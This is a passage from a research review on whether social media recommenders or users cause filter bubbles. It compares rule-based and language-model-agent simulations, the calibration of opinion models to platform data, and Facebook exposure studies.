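| Veider and colleagues | 500 | Rewiring rule and rate on three kinds of network, with network size tested separately |
| Zhao and colleagues | 36 | 1,024 combinations of settings |
| Keijzer and Mäs, bounded confidence | 100 | Three thresholds and three levels of network clustering, in all nine combinations |
| Araújo | 3 to 24 | Strength and distance of repulsion together, most other choices one at a time |

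None of these comparisons is a variance-based analysis, but the designs that combine several choices can reveal interactions. Keijzer and Mäs found, for example, that networks in which people's contacts know each other broke into more opinion groups, especially when the threshold was low. Testing clustering only at a high threshold would have understated this effect.

Testing a wider range of parameter values can matter as much as using a better method. Araújo tested repulsion distances from 0.7 to 1.3, and the ranking of platforms did not change. But the turning point that Keijzer, Mäs and Flache estimated corresponds to 1.6 on Araújo's scale, which is outside that range.

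## Do language-model agents make the simulations more realistic?

Every model described so far uses a formula for how people respond to information. Since about 2023, some researchers have instead had agents' decisions made by a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue and respond to text. Their agents read and write posts in ordinary language and choose whom to follow.

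### From a formula to a prompt

For each decision, the simulation sends the language model a prompt. It usually contains a persona (a short description of the person the agent represents), the posts on the agent's screen, a summary of the agent's earlier actions and a list of permitted actions. Ordinary code turns the model's written reply into an event, such as a new post or a new link. The code still controls who is active, what each agent sees and what the recommender does, so researchers can switch off the recommender as before. But they can no longer read the rule of influence in the code, because it now depends on the prompt and the billions of numbers inside the language model.

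*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, a study from October 2026, uses agents that are among the simplest based on language models. Each holds one of eleven stances on a topic such as remote work, ranging from "as strongly against as you can be" to equally strong support. When a post reaches an agent, the language model receives the agent's stance, a phrase describing its stubbornness, whether the post's author is a contact, and the post itself. The model returns one of the eleven stances, which the code converts to a number between −1 and +1.

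The researchers used this set-up to show that the agents respond to tone, which a formula leaves out. They gave agents on one side of the question a post from the other side, and 53% moved towards its author. When they added a sentence dismissing anyone who disagreed, only 27% did. The post took the same position both times, so a bounded-confidence model would have treated the two versions identically. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (2023), an early survey, argues that language models could make simulated individuals more lifelike and so give more insight into what emerges when they interact. However, sensitivity to tone is realistic only if it resembles people's sensitivity, and the researchers' test had no human participants.

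### A platform with 500 personas

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulates a platform whose users can only post, repost and follow. Its 500 personas come from the American National Election Studies, a survey of voters. Each has a respondent's age, income, religion, party and interests, and a biography written by a language model. In each of 10,000 steps, the simulation picks one agent at random, which may post about a news headline, repost something from its timeline or follow someone. The agents run on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

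Like-minded clusters appeared in all five runs. About 92% of follows linked agents of the same political camp, a figure converted from the index that Larooij and Törnberg report. Attention was also very unequal, with a tenth of the agents holding 75% to 80% of all followers and a tenth of the posts receiving 90% of the reposts. More partisan agents had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts.

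Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, but their platform contains a simple one. Half of each ten-post timeline comes from accounts the agent follows, and the other half consists of popular posts by strangers. Their tests of six interventions, also with five runs each, help show what this recommender contributes.

| Change to the platform | Followers of the most-followed agent | Main effect |
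|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | Attention much more equal, partisans' advantage larger |
| Strangers' posts with few reposts favoured | 132 | Attention somewhat more equal |
| Posts from the other party favoured | 188 | Little change |
| Posts that score high for empathy and reasoning favoured | 168 | Partisans' advantage smaller, same-camp follows down to 87% |
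| Repost and follower counts hidden | 190 | Agents follow and repost more |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | Little change |

Replacing popular posts with recent ones lowered the Gini coefficient for followers from 0.83 to 0.51, so the recommender caused much of the inequality. The agents still tended to follow like-minded agents. Larooij and Törnberg made each intervention stronger than a commercial platform would, and they regard the effects as upper limits.

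The remaining cause is the agents' choice of whom to follow, which was part of every run. Hiding biographies removed one clue to a stranger's politics, but the posts still gave others. The language model determines how strongly agents prefer like-minded users, and 92% looks high. In the 2016 Pew survey, only 17% of Twitter users described their networks as mostly like-minded. The comparison is loose because people also follow friends and football clubs, whereas these agents post only about the news. Still, it suggests that the simulated users care more about party than real ones do.

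### What the recommender added in two other simulations

*SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a short-video service like TikTok with 20 agents that each receive five videos per round. The agents see text descriptions of real videos from a Chinese platform, which fall into 21 broad categories and 232 narrow ones. An agent can watch, like, comment on, save, skip or dislike a video, and a collaborative-filtering recommender retrains on these reactions.

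The language model gives these agents tastes that a fixed list of interests would not contain. One agent with an interest in history watched a video about Soviet leaders, then skipped the next history video because it wasn't about Soviet leaders. The researchers also tested two ways of describing the agents' motives in the prompt. Some agents had a reason for using the service, such as entertainment or looking for information, and others had random scores on five personality traits. In both versions, the variety of categories agents watched fell sharply in the first few rounds. It partly recovered among agents with a reason but stayed low among agents with personality scores. The description of the user therefore changed the size of the bubble while the recommender stayed the same.

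Sukiennik and colleagues compared different recommender settings but never ran the simulation without the recommender, so how much it added is unknown. One setting was the share of first-round videos that matched an agent's declared interests. Shares of 0%, 25% and 100% all gave more variety by the end than the default of 50%. There is no obvious reason why both extremes should give more variety than the middle, and with 20 agents the pattern may be due to chance. Variety was also higher when the recommender gave more weight to comments and saves than to likes, and counted skips as a negative signal.

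One of their measures can't detect a bubble that everyone shares. It counts an agent as being in a filter bubble if that agent encountered fewer categories than the median agent. If all 20 agents went from five categories to one, none would fall below the median, and the measure would report no bubbles.

The October 2026 study does have a baseline without a recommender. Its 100 agents have five contacts each on average, and in each of 200 steps one agent writes a post that reaches its contacts. The researchers tested a link recommender, which adds 200 connections before the simulation starts, and a content recommender, which shows each post to four more people. Each recommender chose either people with many shared contacts or people who were close in both network position and opinion. Every condition used the same ten networks and starting opinions.

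Without a recommender, the variance of opinions ended at 0.64 out of a possible 1. The recommenders added between 0.05 and 0.12. The initial variance was roughly 0.15, calculated from the study's starting rule, so contact between ordinary neighbours produced about 80% to 90% of the rise in the runs with recommenders. Link and content recommenders had similar effects, and the content recommender that took opinions into account caused the largest increase.

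Some of the increase came from greater contact, because a recommended post reached about nine people instead of five and gave agents more chances to change their minds. When the researchers stopped each recommender run once it reached the baseline's total number of exposures, after 113 steps on average, the differences shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they did not include a random recommender as a control. The agents also accept every suggested contact and never drop one, so the simulation cannot show what users' own choices of contacts would add.

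### Reproducing an echo chamber

In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues tried to reproduce a 2025 echo-chamber study by Wang and co-workers. EASE splits a simulation into environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation, so that researchers can change one part and keep the rest. Wang's agents read the opinions of like-minded neighbours, summarise them in a short-term memory, merge the summaries into a long-term memory and update their beliefs once per simulated day. Both teams ran the simulation on three kinds of network. Sarangi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and averaged five runs.

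| Network | Change in polarisation, original / reproduced | Change in correlation with neighbours, original / reproduced | Change in disagreement with neighbours, original / reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | +0.58 / +0.59 | +0.67 / +0.58 | −0.47 / −0.36 |
| Small-world | +0.58 / +0.52 | +0.40 / +0.30 | −0.19 / +0.02 |
| Random | +0.94 / +0.46 | +0.49 / +0.35 | +0.16 / +0.05 |

The scale-free network result replicated well. Polarisation and likeness between neighbours also rose on the other two networks, but disagreement did not fall on the small-world network, and polarisation on the random network rose only half as much as in the original. Rerunning the original code also gave numbers different from the published ones, so the new software is probably not the only reason for the differences. Language models give varying answers to the same prompt, and a company can change the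 model behind its online service.

Sarangi and colleagues then varied whom the agents read. On the scale-free network, polarisation rose by 0.59 when agents read like-minded neighbours and by 0.30 when they read randomly chosen ones, so selection by similarity accounts for about half of the increase. When agents read opponents, polarisation fell by 0.34. Neighbours ended up about equally similar to each other in all three cases.

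They also moved the agents to a Twitter-like platform, where the agents could post, reply and like. They varied two details of the prompt, a reminder of the agent's own previous opinion and the elaborate memory.

| Memory | Rise in polarisation with the reminder | Rise in polarisation without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's short-term and long-term memory | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Simpler memory | 0.51 | 0.26 |

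The reminder and the memory together produced about 70% of the rise, and their effects hardly overlapped. Neither is a social cause or a recommender, and the 2025 study gave readers no reason to suspect them. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, removed the echo chamber. Opinions still spread apart, but the correlation between neighbours' opinions fell from 0.41 to −0.11.

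### Opinions that come from the training data

Critics object that the agents may repeat descriptions of people from the language model's training text. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), later published in a journal as *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. They concluded that language models may make the existing problems of agent-based modeling worse. The training text includes social science, so a model may have learned from published studies that partisans form echo chambers. An agent described as a Republican might then follow Republicans because the studies report that Republicans do so, and the resulting cluster would repeat earlier findings.

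The review also cites evidence that language models exaggerate stereotypes when they play members of a group. The opposite fault is also possible, since according to *Position: LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, their output is so uniform that they act as an "average persona". Both faults matter for filter bubbles because whether a population splits can depend on its mix of open- and closed-minded people. Larooij and Törnberg also describe a replication in which agents on a simulated Reddit were more likely than people to follow an existing like or dislike on a comment.

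A preference inherited from training can have a small effect per post that adds up over a run. In the October 2026 study, GPT-4.1-mini moved agents towards remote work by an average of 0.022 per post, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek moved them away by 0.029. An agent in the baseline receives about ten posts in a run. If those averages held throughout, it would drift by 0.2 to 0.3, or one to one and a half steps on the scale of eleven stances, whatever its neighbours thought.

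Defenders can reply that a fixed rule also has a source, the modeller's intuition, and that researchers can at least compare a language model's behaviour with people's. Li, Wertz and colleagues made such a comparison in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (November 2026). They gave 13,835 GPT-4o-mini agents feeds of 40 real tweets, replaced two or four of the tweets with news, and compared the effect with that of a field experiment that put more news in people's YouTube recommendations.

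Since the two experiments differed in how much news they added, Li and colleagues divided the rise in the news share of people's activity by the rise in the news share of their feed. The result was 1.36 for the people, 1.33 for agents with two added posts and 1.11 for agents with four. This agreement is closer than most such simulations can achieve, but the ratio overstates the similarity, because an agent that reacted to posts at random would score about 1. The excess over 1 is more informative, and it is 0.36 for the people and 0.33 or 0.11 for the agents. The YouTube experiment also measured watching, whereas the agents liked, commented, reposted and followed.

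### Sensitivity to the prompt

In the October 2026 prompt, the researchers tell the language model that an agreeable post can strengthen a view, a convincing one can persuade, and a strongly opposing one can provoke resistance, though one post usually changes little. The instructions therefore include reinforcement, assimilative influence and repulsive influence, and in rule-based models the choice among these can reverse a recommender's effect.

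The agents used all three. After reading a post from the other side, they moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. The Dutch experiment by Keijzer, Mäs and Flache gave only weak evidence of such movement in people. An average can hide individuals who move away, so the two results do not strictly conflict. But the repulsion in the simulation is not based on measurements of people, and it probably makes the final opinions more extreme.

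A few words in a prompt can also hide a recommender's effect. In another experiment by Sarangi and colleagues, agents running on Qwen3.5-4B took implausibly many actions on a timeline of ten posts: 16.9 with a recommender trained on Twitter data and 15.6 in chronological order. After the researchers asked the agents to behave realistically and to reason before acting, the figures fell to a more lifelike 2.14 and 2.11, and the agents no longer responded to the recommender. An earlier limit of 12 actions had also hidden the difference, because nearly all agents reached it.

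The best way to address this concern is to repeat the simulation under other conditions. The October 2026 study found higher polarisation with recommenders in most combinations of three language models and four topics, and on a second kind of network. Larooij and Törnberg saw the same qualitative patterns on their basic platform with two other models. These checks make it less likely that a quirk of one model produced the results. They do not test the effect of the prompt, which was the same for every model in the October study.

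### Mechanisms that researchers cannot switch off

In the triple-filter model, a researcher can change the latitude of acceptance without changing anything else, but a language model has no such parameter. A researcher can describe an agent as open-minded, but the phrase may also make it more polite, more talkative or more left-wing, and no one can tell whether it does by reading the code. In their review, Larooij and Törnberg cite this opacity as a reason language models make simulations harder to interpret. A counterfactual run can still show how the recommender affects these agents, but not which of their habits the effect depends on.

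In their reproduction, Sarangi and colleagues partly isolated the causes of the echo chamber. They switched off the reminder, the memory and the selection by similarity one at a time, and learned more about the echo chamber than the original study had revealed. The language model itself remains a single component, which researchers can replace but not take apart. The October 2026 researchers instead measured its responses from outside. They varied the opinions of sender and receiver and found that agents were most likely to change their minds when the two opinions were 0.4 to 0.6 apart, and seldom did so at the maximum distance of 2. A modeller could turn these measurements into an explicit rule and then switch parts of it off.

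Cost limits the use of language-model agents. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a small simulation, with 100 agents who interact ten times in each of 100 steps, would cost about $5 per run at OpenAI's lowest prices of June 2025, assuming very short texts. At that price, the 270,000 runs of the sensitivity analysis described in the previous section would cost about $1.35 million.

Few teams have compared their agents with people as Li and colleagues did. Of the 35 simulations in the review, 15 relied only on subjective judgements, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and some researchers asked a language model to make that judgement. About half used some objective comparison with outside data, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models. They add that these comparisons often tested the wrong thing. A realistic writing style, for example, is poor evidence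 that agents follow people for realistic reasons. *Position: Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) calls on researchers to agree on shared benchmarks and open data before adding more simulations.

### Which language models researchers have tested

| Study | Main language model | Others tested |
|---|---|---|
| Larooij and Törnberg, 500 personas | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.2-8b, DeepSeek-R1 (basic platform only) |
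| Sukiennik and colleagues | Not named | None reported |
| October 2026 polarisation study | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| Sarangi and colleagues, echo chambers | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | None |

None of the five studies used the strongest models available in late 2026, presumably because a single run can need hundreds of thousands of answers. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the only 2026 models they used, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B, are built to be cheap.

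Stronger models may correct some of the faults. Sarangi and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote more varied posts than GPT-4o-mini, which is relevant to the complaint that agents are too alike. But they also found that changing GPT-4o-mini's instructions increased the variation among agents by more than the gap between the two models. In the experiment on activity, a larger version of Qwen took about 20 actions on the ten-post timeline, compared with 16 for the smaller version, so it was further from human behaviour on that measure.

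## Can a model be fitted to a real platform?

Researchers can fit an agent-based model to data from a real platform, but a good fit rarely shows whether users or software caused the platform's filter bubbles. Calibration means setting a model's parameters from data, such as estimating how often people post from platform records. Validation means testing the model's output against data not used to set the parameters. For example, a researcher could calibrate a model on a platform's records from January, then validate it by comparing its predictions with the records from February.

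Researchers can also calibrate just one part of a model, as Chueca Del Cerro did by taking agents' starting opinions from a survey. Validation is rarer. Lenti, Monti and De Francisci Morales (2023) write in *Likelihood-Based Methods Improve Parameter Estimation in Opinion Dynamics Models* that researchers have tested few opinion models against evidence, despite the huge amount of social media data.

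### Two causes, one network

A hypothetical example shows why a good fit doesn't identify the cause. Two platforms each have two political camps of equal size. On both, the software suggests 200 new contacts to a typical user, who accepts 50.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded people suggested | 100 | 150 |
| Opponents suggested | 100 | 50 |
| Like-minded suggestions accepted | 40 (40%) | 40 (27%) |
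| Suggestions of opponents accepted | 10 (10%) | 10 (20%) |
| Like-minded share of contacts | 80% | 80% |

Platform A has strong homophily and no recommender to speak of, since its suggestions are random. Its users are four times as likely to accept a like-minded person as an opponent. Users of Platform B are only a third more likely to do so, but the software suggests three like-minded people for every opponent. In both cases

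like-minded contacts / opposing contacts = users' preference × recommender's tilt

which is 4 × 1 on Platform A and 4/3 × 3 on Platform B. Someone who has only the list of contacts knows that the product is 4. A preference of 2 and a tilt of 2 would fit just as well. Modellers call this problem equifinality, meaning that different models or parameter values lead to the same output.

Validating against more data of the same kind doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that 80% of next month's new contacts will be like-minded. Their predictions differ only if something changes. For example, if both platforms switched to random suggestions, the share would stay at 80% on Platform A and fall to 57% on Platform B.

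Records of what users were offered and turned down would help distinguish the two explanations, because the acceptance rates in the table differ. But a good recommender on Platform B would choose opponents whom the user is likely to accept, such as colleagues, so the 20% overstates how readily the user would accept an ordinary opponent. Random suggestions to a small group of users would remove this bias, though that requires an experiment on the platform. Records from before and after the platform introduced its recommender would also help, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

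Outside researchers sometimes find a substitute for the missing record of what people were offered. *Political Polarization in Online News Consumption* (Garimella and Smith, 2021) compares the browsing histories of tens of thousands of people with the links between news sites. People's browsing was more partisan than the links could explain, which points to their own choices. But links between websites are only part of what people are offered, and a social media feed is different for each user.

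### The same interval, read in two ways

A published model can reproduce patterns from a real platform without showing whether the platform's recommender helped cause them. *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks* (Baumann et al., 2019) assumes that people influence each other, that some are more active than others and that similar people interact more. Its simulation reproduced two patterns in Twitter debates on three topics: users' opinions resembled those of their contacts, and the most active users held the most extreme opinions. The model's main assumptions did not include a recommender.

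Valensise, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi (2022), in *The drivers of online polarization*, fitted a model with an algorithm to data from Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab. In their simulation, a user with opinion *x* hears only from contacts whose opinions lie between

x − α + β and x + α + β

where α sets the width of the interval and β shifts it towards the nearer extreme. When β is 0, this is the interval of the bounded-confidence model. Deffuant and colleagues treated it as the limit of what a person will listen to, whereas Valensise and colleagues treat it as the limit of what the platform shows. The simulation runs identically under either reading.

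They tried 900 combinations of parameters. For each one, they plotted every user's opinion against the average opinion of that user's contacts, and measured how far this plot was from those for the real platforms. They report that their model captured extreme polarisation better than two other models, including Baumann's. The better fit is evidence about the shape of the filter, including the extra parameter that strengthens ties inside the interval and weakens those outside it. But the best-fitting value of α for Reddit could reflect Reddit's software, its users or both.

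### Measuring the range of people's contacts

*Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (Luan, Pansanella and colleagues, April 2026) also uses bounded confidence, but to describe users' contacts rather than to simulate opinion change. Each user's opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and their "confidence range" is the difference between the highest and lowest opinions among the people they reply to or follow.

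| Data | What counts as a contact | Source of the opinion score | Median confidence range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's r/politics forum, 24 months from May 2018 | Someone the user replied to | Software that rates posts as for or against Trump | 0.29 to 0.36, depending on the month |
| Italian tweets on Covid vaccination, March 2021 | Someone the user replied to | A language model's rating of the user's tweets | 0.19 |
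| Six political topics on Twitter in the United States | Someone the user follows | Political leaning of the websites the user linked to | 0.29 to 0.56, depending on the topic |

To test whether these ranges are narrow, the researchers gave every user as many randomly drawn contacts as they really had. The real ranges were narrower in all three datasets. A stricter test required the random contacts to fit into an interval as wide as the user's real range. On Reddit, real contacts were on average closer to the user than the random ones for 55% to 58% of users, against about 50% expected by chance. In the follower networks the figure was generally above 60%, and for more than 70% of users the most distant real contact was closer than the most distant random one. Homophily was therefore present in all three datasets, but it was modest among people who reply to each other.

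The range of a user's contacts' opinions grows with the number of contacts, so the median ranges are poor estimates of the latitude of acceptance. If opinions were spread evenly and people chose contacts at random, two contacts would lie 0.33 apart on average, while ten would span 0.82. In the vaccination data, users who replied to anyone replied to fewer than two people on average, which probably helps to explain the narrow median range of 0.19. In the abortion network, users followed about 25 people on average, and the median range was 0.56. A modeller who treated these ranges as latitudes would conclude that followers are more tolerant than repliers, but the comparisons with random contacts suggest the opposite.

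A range also doesn't prove that people have a cut-off, since any set of contacts has a highest and a lowest opinion. Interest that faded gradually with distance could produce narrow ranges too. The data are too irregular to show which explanation is right. For 75% to 87% of users, the number of contacts tended to fall as the difference in opinion grew, but it fell steadily for only 3% to 9%. Some of the irregularity may come from replies written to attack someone.

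Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate users' choices from the platform's filtering or from a shortage of people with other views, so they call the range they measure "effective". They think it plausible that recommenders amplify preferences people already have rather than create barriers. This is a reasonable guess about Platform A in the example above but a poor one about Platform B, and their data fit both. They also don't claim that people's opinions change as bounded confidence predicts. An earlier analysis of the Reddit data, by a group that included Pansanella, found only limited support for that prediction.

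### Estimating parameters from behaviour

Other researchers estimate a model's parameters from traces, the records that people's actions leave behind. They usually run the simulation with many different parameter values and keep those whose output is most like the data. They have to choose which features to compare, such as the average number of interactions per day, and the estimates depend on that choice.

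A more direct method calculates how probable the observed events would be for each value of the parameter, and picks the value that makes them most probable. Lenti, Monti and De Francisci Morales did this for the bounded-confidence model. In their version, two agents whose opinions are a distance *d* apart influence each other with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−ρ(ε − d)))

where ε is the confidence threshold and ρ, set to 16, controls how sharp it is. Suppose a researcher records four meetings. Agents 0.1 and 0.2 apart influenced each other, while agents 0.3 and 0.4 apart did not. If ε is 0.25, the probability of exactly this record is 0.92 × 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.92, or 0.40. If ε is 0.4, it is 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.17 × 0.50, or 0.08. The first value is therefore five times as well supported.

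In tests with 100 simulated agents, this method estimated a threshold between 0 and 0.5 with a median error of 0.013, compared with 0.040 for the usual approach. It also worked when the researchers hid part of the data. In one version, they could see who had met only when the meeting had an effect, as with retweets, which reveal agreement but seldom disagreement. In another, they had only rough signs of the agents' opinions, such as hashtags.

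Related methods can estimate more complicated models. *Learning Opinion Dynamics From Social Traces* (Monti, 2020) describes a way to reconstruct how hidden opinions changed over time and to compare competing hypotheses about influence. *Variational Inference of Parameters in Opinion Dynamics Models* (Lenti, Silvestri and De Francisci Morales, 2024) estimates both the threshold for attraction and the distance at which influence becomes repulsive, and identifies which of 200 agents were leaders or followers. These estimates could be useful because the direction of influence can reverse a recommender's effect.

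However, in most of these tests, researchers fit a model to data that the same model generated. Such tests show that the method finds the right answer if the model is true, but even then it can fail. Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, simulated agents and gave the estimation method their starting opinions, every meeting and its outcome. The method estimated the confidence threshold accurately, but its estimate of how far agents move when they influence each other was 10% to 15% too high. When the researchers estimated both parameters at once, quite different pairs of estimates fitted the data almost equally well for some true values of the parameters. They expect the problem to be worse in more complex models with less complete data.

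None of the bounded-confidence tests includes a recommender. Their agents meet at random, whereas on a real platform the software decides many of the meetings. Suppose people would accept posts up to 0.4 away from their own opinion, but their feed shows only posts within 0.2. Every retweet will then come from within 0.2. A researcher who has only the retweets and assumes random meetings will conclude that people's threshold is about 0.2, although the feed set that limit. More retweets will make the researcher more confident in this wrong estimate.

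### A model of French political Twitter

In *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society?*, Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2024) built a model with a recommender and took most of the rest from data on French politics. The 2023 version of the paper, *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, describes how they drew on 500 million political tweets from 2016 to 2022 and calibrated the model on autumn 2021, a few months before the presidential election. They estimated how often each account posted and retweeted, and inferred its political position from whom it retweeted. They measured negativity for only 500 users, using software to rate 190,000 of their tweets, and drew each agent's share of negative posts from the shares found among users with similar opinions.

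They also estimated that the probability of retweeting a post fell roughly exponentially as the author's opinion became more distant from the user's own, with no sharp threshold. The shape of this decline differed between camps, with supporters of Emmanuel Macron retweeting further to the right than to the left. The researchers then used a program to search for the formula that best described how opinions changed. It found the same kind of rule that Deffuant and colleagues had assumed about 20 years earlier, except that the size of the step differs between people. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers inferred opinions from a map in which accounts that retweet each other lie close together. Someone who retweets a new author therefore moves towards that author on the map whether or not they have changed their mind.

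To validate the model, they forecast opinions for November, the month after the fitting period. The forecasts were about as accurate as the fit, in which more than three quarters of opinions were within 0.05 of the real ones on a scale two units long. If most people's opinions hardly change in a month, a forecast of no change would also do well, so users whose opinions did change are a better test. Among those whose opinions moved by more than 0.05, the error was less than a quarter of the movement in over 60% of cases.

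The researchers compared a chronological feed with three that ranked posts by how likely the user was to share them. The three feeds predicted this from how negative the posts were ("Neg"), from popularity and past contact with the author ("Pop"), or from both ("PopNeg"). Neg showed users 26% more negative content on average than the chronological feed, and showed some users over 300% more. With Pop and PopNeg, opinions varied less within groups and the groups were further apart. Neg had no such effect in these runs.

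PopNeg also came closest to the real number of retweets between pairs of accounts that interacted more than ten times a month. This doesn't establish that Twitter ranked posts by popularity and negativity, because a ranking with different inputs could produce much the same feed. Researchers quoted by Stafford, in *The better algorithms of our nature*, point out that the ranking code the company released in 2023 made no direct mention of emotion. They suggest that negative posts may rise anyway because they attract attention. The code is from two years after the tweets, so we can't tell from it how Twitter ranked posts in 2021.

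The main obstacle was the lack of data on what appeared on users' screens. Chavalarias and colleagues instead assumed that people read down their feed until they had made their usual number of retweets. They also had to start from a network of past retweets and quotes, so a simulated switch to a chronological feed began with clusters that Twitter's own recommender had helped to create. A month was too short to undo these clusters, and the overall division of the retweet network hardly depended on which recommender the simulation used.

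To get around this, the researchers ran a second set of simulations with 25,000 agents in an artificial network. After two months, the network was more divided and opinions more fragmented with the ranked feeds than with the chronological one. These runs give a fairer picture of what a recommender can do, but they rely more on assumptions. The researchers couldn't estimate how much disagreement makes someone unfollow an account, so they chose a value and checked that others gave similar results. Their conclusion that maximising engagement "necessarily" polarises opinion is too strong, because Neg didn't polarise opinion in the real network.

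### Simulation as a kind of experiment

Winecoff and colleagues argue that many simulations of recommenders shouldn't be judged by how closely they resemble a platform. They contrast Schelling's model of segregation with a working model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s. The bay model had to be realistic because it was built to find out what a proposed dam would do, so its pumps were adjusted to match measurements from the real bay. Schelling's model is more like a laboratory experiment, which leaves out most of reality to test one cause. Adding realistic detail to such a model can make its result harder to interpret.

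Winecoff and colleagues hold simulations to the standards of experiments and find that many don't meet them. They compared four simulations of filter bubbles that seemed to disagree about whether users or algorithms were responsible. The four differed in how they defined filter bubbles, how users behaved and how the recommender worked, so nobody could tell which difference explained the disagreement. The team took months to reproduce two published simulations, one by Chaney and colleagues, although both papers were detailed. They recommend that nearly every study report a few core measures alongside its own, and that researchers share software for common components and make their code open.

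The team's tool, *T-RECS*, was meant to provide some of that shared software. The field has not settled on one tool since. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) lists five other simulation environments that researchers have used. Shared measures would make results easier to compare, but they wouldn't solve the problem of the two platforms, whose networks are identical on any measure of who is connected to whom.

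Simulated users can only follow their rules, whereas people in a laboratory experiment can behave in ways the experimenter didn't expect. A simulation can show that a cause is sufficient to produce an effect in the model, but only outside data can show that the cause operates on a real platform. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) similarly warns that a recommender's success in simulation doesn't justify claims about how it would perform in practice.

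### What the models leave out

Real recommenders use many more signals than simulated ones, and companies keep most of them secret. Leaving these signals out of a model probably affects the size of the result more than its direction, as long as the goal of the ranking is right. In the French model, the most useful input for predicting a retweet was how often the user had retweeted the same author before. Software with that one signal can favour like-minded posts without any information about opinions. Getting the goal wrong, for example by assuming that the platform selects for similarity when it selects for controversy, is likely to cause a larger error.

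Few simulations include advertising, which takes up space in the feed. If one post in ten is an advertisement aimed at people regardless of opinion, and 80% of the other posts are agreeable, the agreeable share falls only to 77%, so leaving out such advertisements should change little. Political campaigns that aim their advertisements at supporters could matter more, particularly before an election.

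Differences between users are more likely to change the answer. Agents in the triple-filter model all post equally often, but on Twitter the most active users tend to have the most extreme opinions. If a fifth of users are extreme and post four times as much as the rest, they write half of all posts. Even a chronological feed would then contain many extreme posts, and a researcher using a model with equally active agents would wrongly attribute them to the ranking. Averages can also hide differences in how much users are affected. In the French simulations, the average excess of negative content was 26%, but some users had almost none and others had more than ten times the average.

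Most models hold the supply of content fixed or generate it at random. This is the omission most likely to mislead, because people who post content respond to what the ranking rewards. After Facebook began in 2018 to favour posts that provoke reactions, its own researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage, according to leaked documents that Chavalarias and colleagues cite.

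Suppose 40% of the posts available to a user are negative and the ranking raises the share in the feed to 50%. The feed is then 1.25 times as negative as the supply. Authors respond by writing more negative posts, until 60% of the supply and 66% of the feed are negative. The ratio has fallen to 1.1, so by this measure the algorithm looks less harmful, although the feed is much more negative and the ranking caused the change in supply. Switching the ranking off would lower the negative share of the feed to 60%, not 40%, until authors changed their habits again.

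A model fitted to one period can go out of date even if it was right at the time. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021), written from an industry perspective, notes that the results of controlled experiments on live platforms also apply less well to other settings when conditions keep changing.

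## Do experiments on real platforms agree with the simulations?

Experiments on real platforms support the simulations in finding that recommenders change what people see and that people favour agreeable material without help from software. But most experiments have found small effects on political attitudes or none, whereas in many models whole populations split into camps. The experiments last from minutes to months and change the feeds of a few thousand people among millions, so a small measured effect doesn't always contradict a model.

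### Friends, ranking and clicks

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) tried to measure how much friends, software and users' own choices each narrow the news. For 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles, they compared the news that friends shared, the news that the ranked feed showed and the news that users clicked, and counted how much of each came from sources aligned with the other side.

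| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing share if users got news from random people | 45% | 40% |
| Opposing share of what friends post | 24% | 35% |
| Relative reduction due to ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Relative reduction due to users' clicks | 6% | 17% |

The lower two rows compare opposing articles with agreeable ones. For a liberal, for instance, an opposing article was 8% less likely to get through the ranking. When the steps are applied in turn, the share of opposing articles a liberal sees falls from 45% to 24% because of friends, to about 22.5% after ranking and to about 21.5% after clicks. A conservative's share falls from 40% to 35%, then to 34% and 30%. Friends account for nine tenths of the narrowing among liberals and about half among conservatives, and ranking accounts for about a tenth in both groups.

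Bakshy and colleagues conclude that users' choices limit exposure more than the algorithm does. This holds for conservatives, but among liberals, ranking limited exposure slightly more than clicks did. The journal's editorial summary gives larger figures, roughly 15% for ranking and 70% for clicks. The comparison also attributes everything that happened before ranking to friends, although Facebook's link recommender had suggested some of those friends. The ranking algorithm had itself learned partly from earlier clicks.

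Like-minded content was common on Facebook but rarely all that users saw. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on all active adult users in the United States and found that the median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other political side. Only 20.6% of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources.

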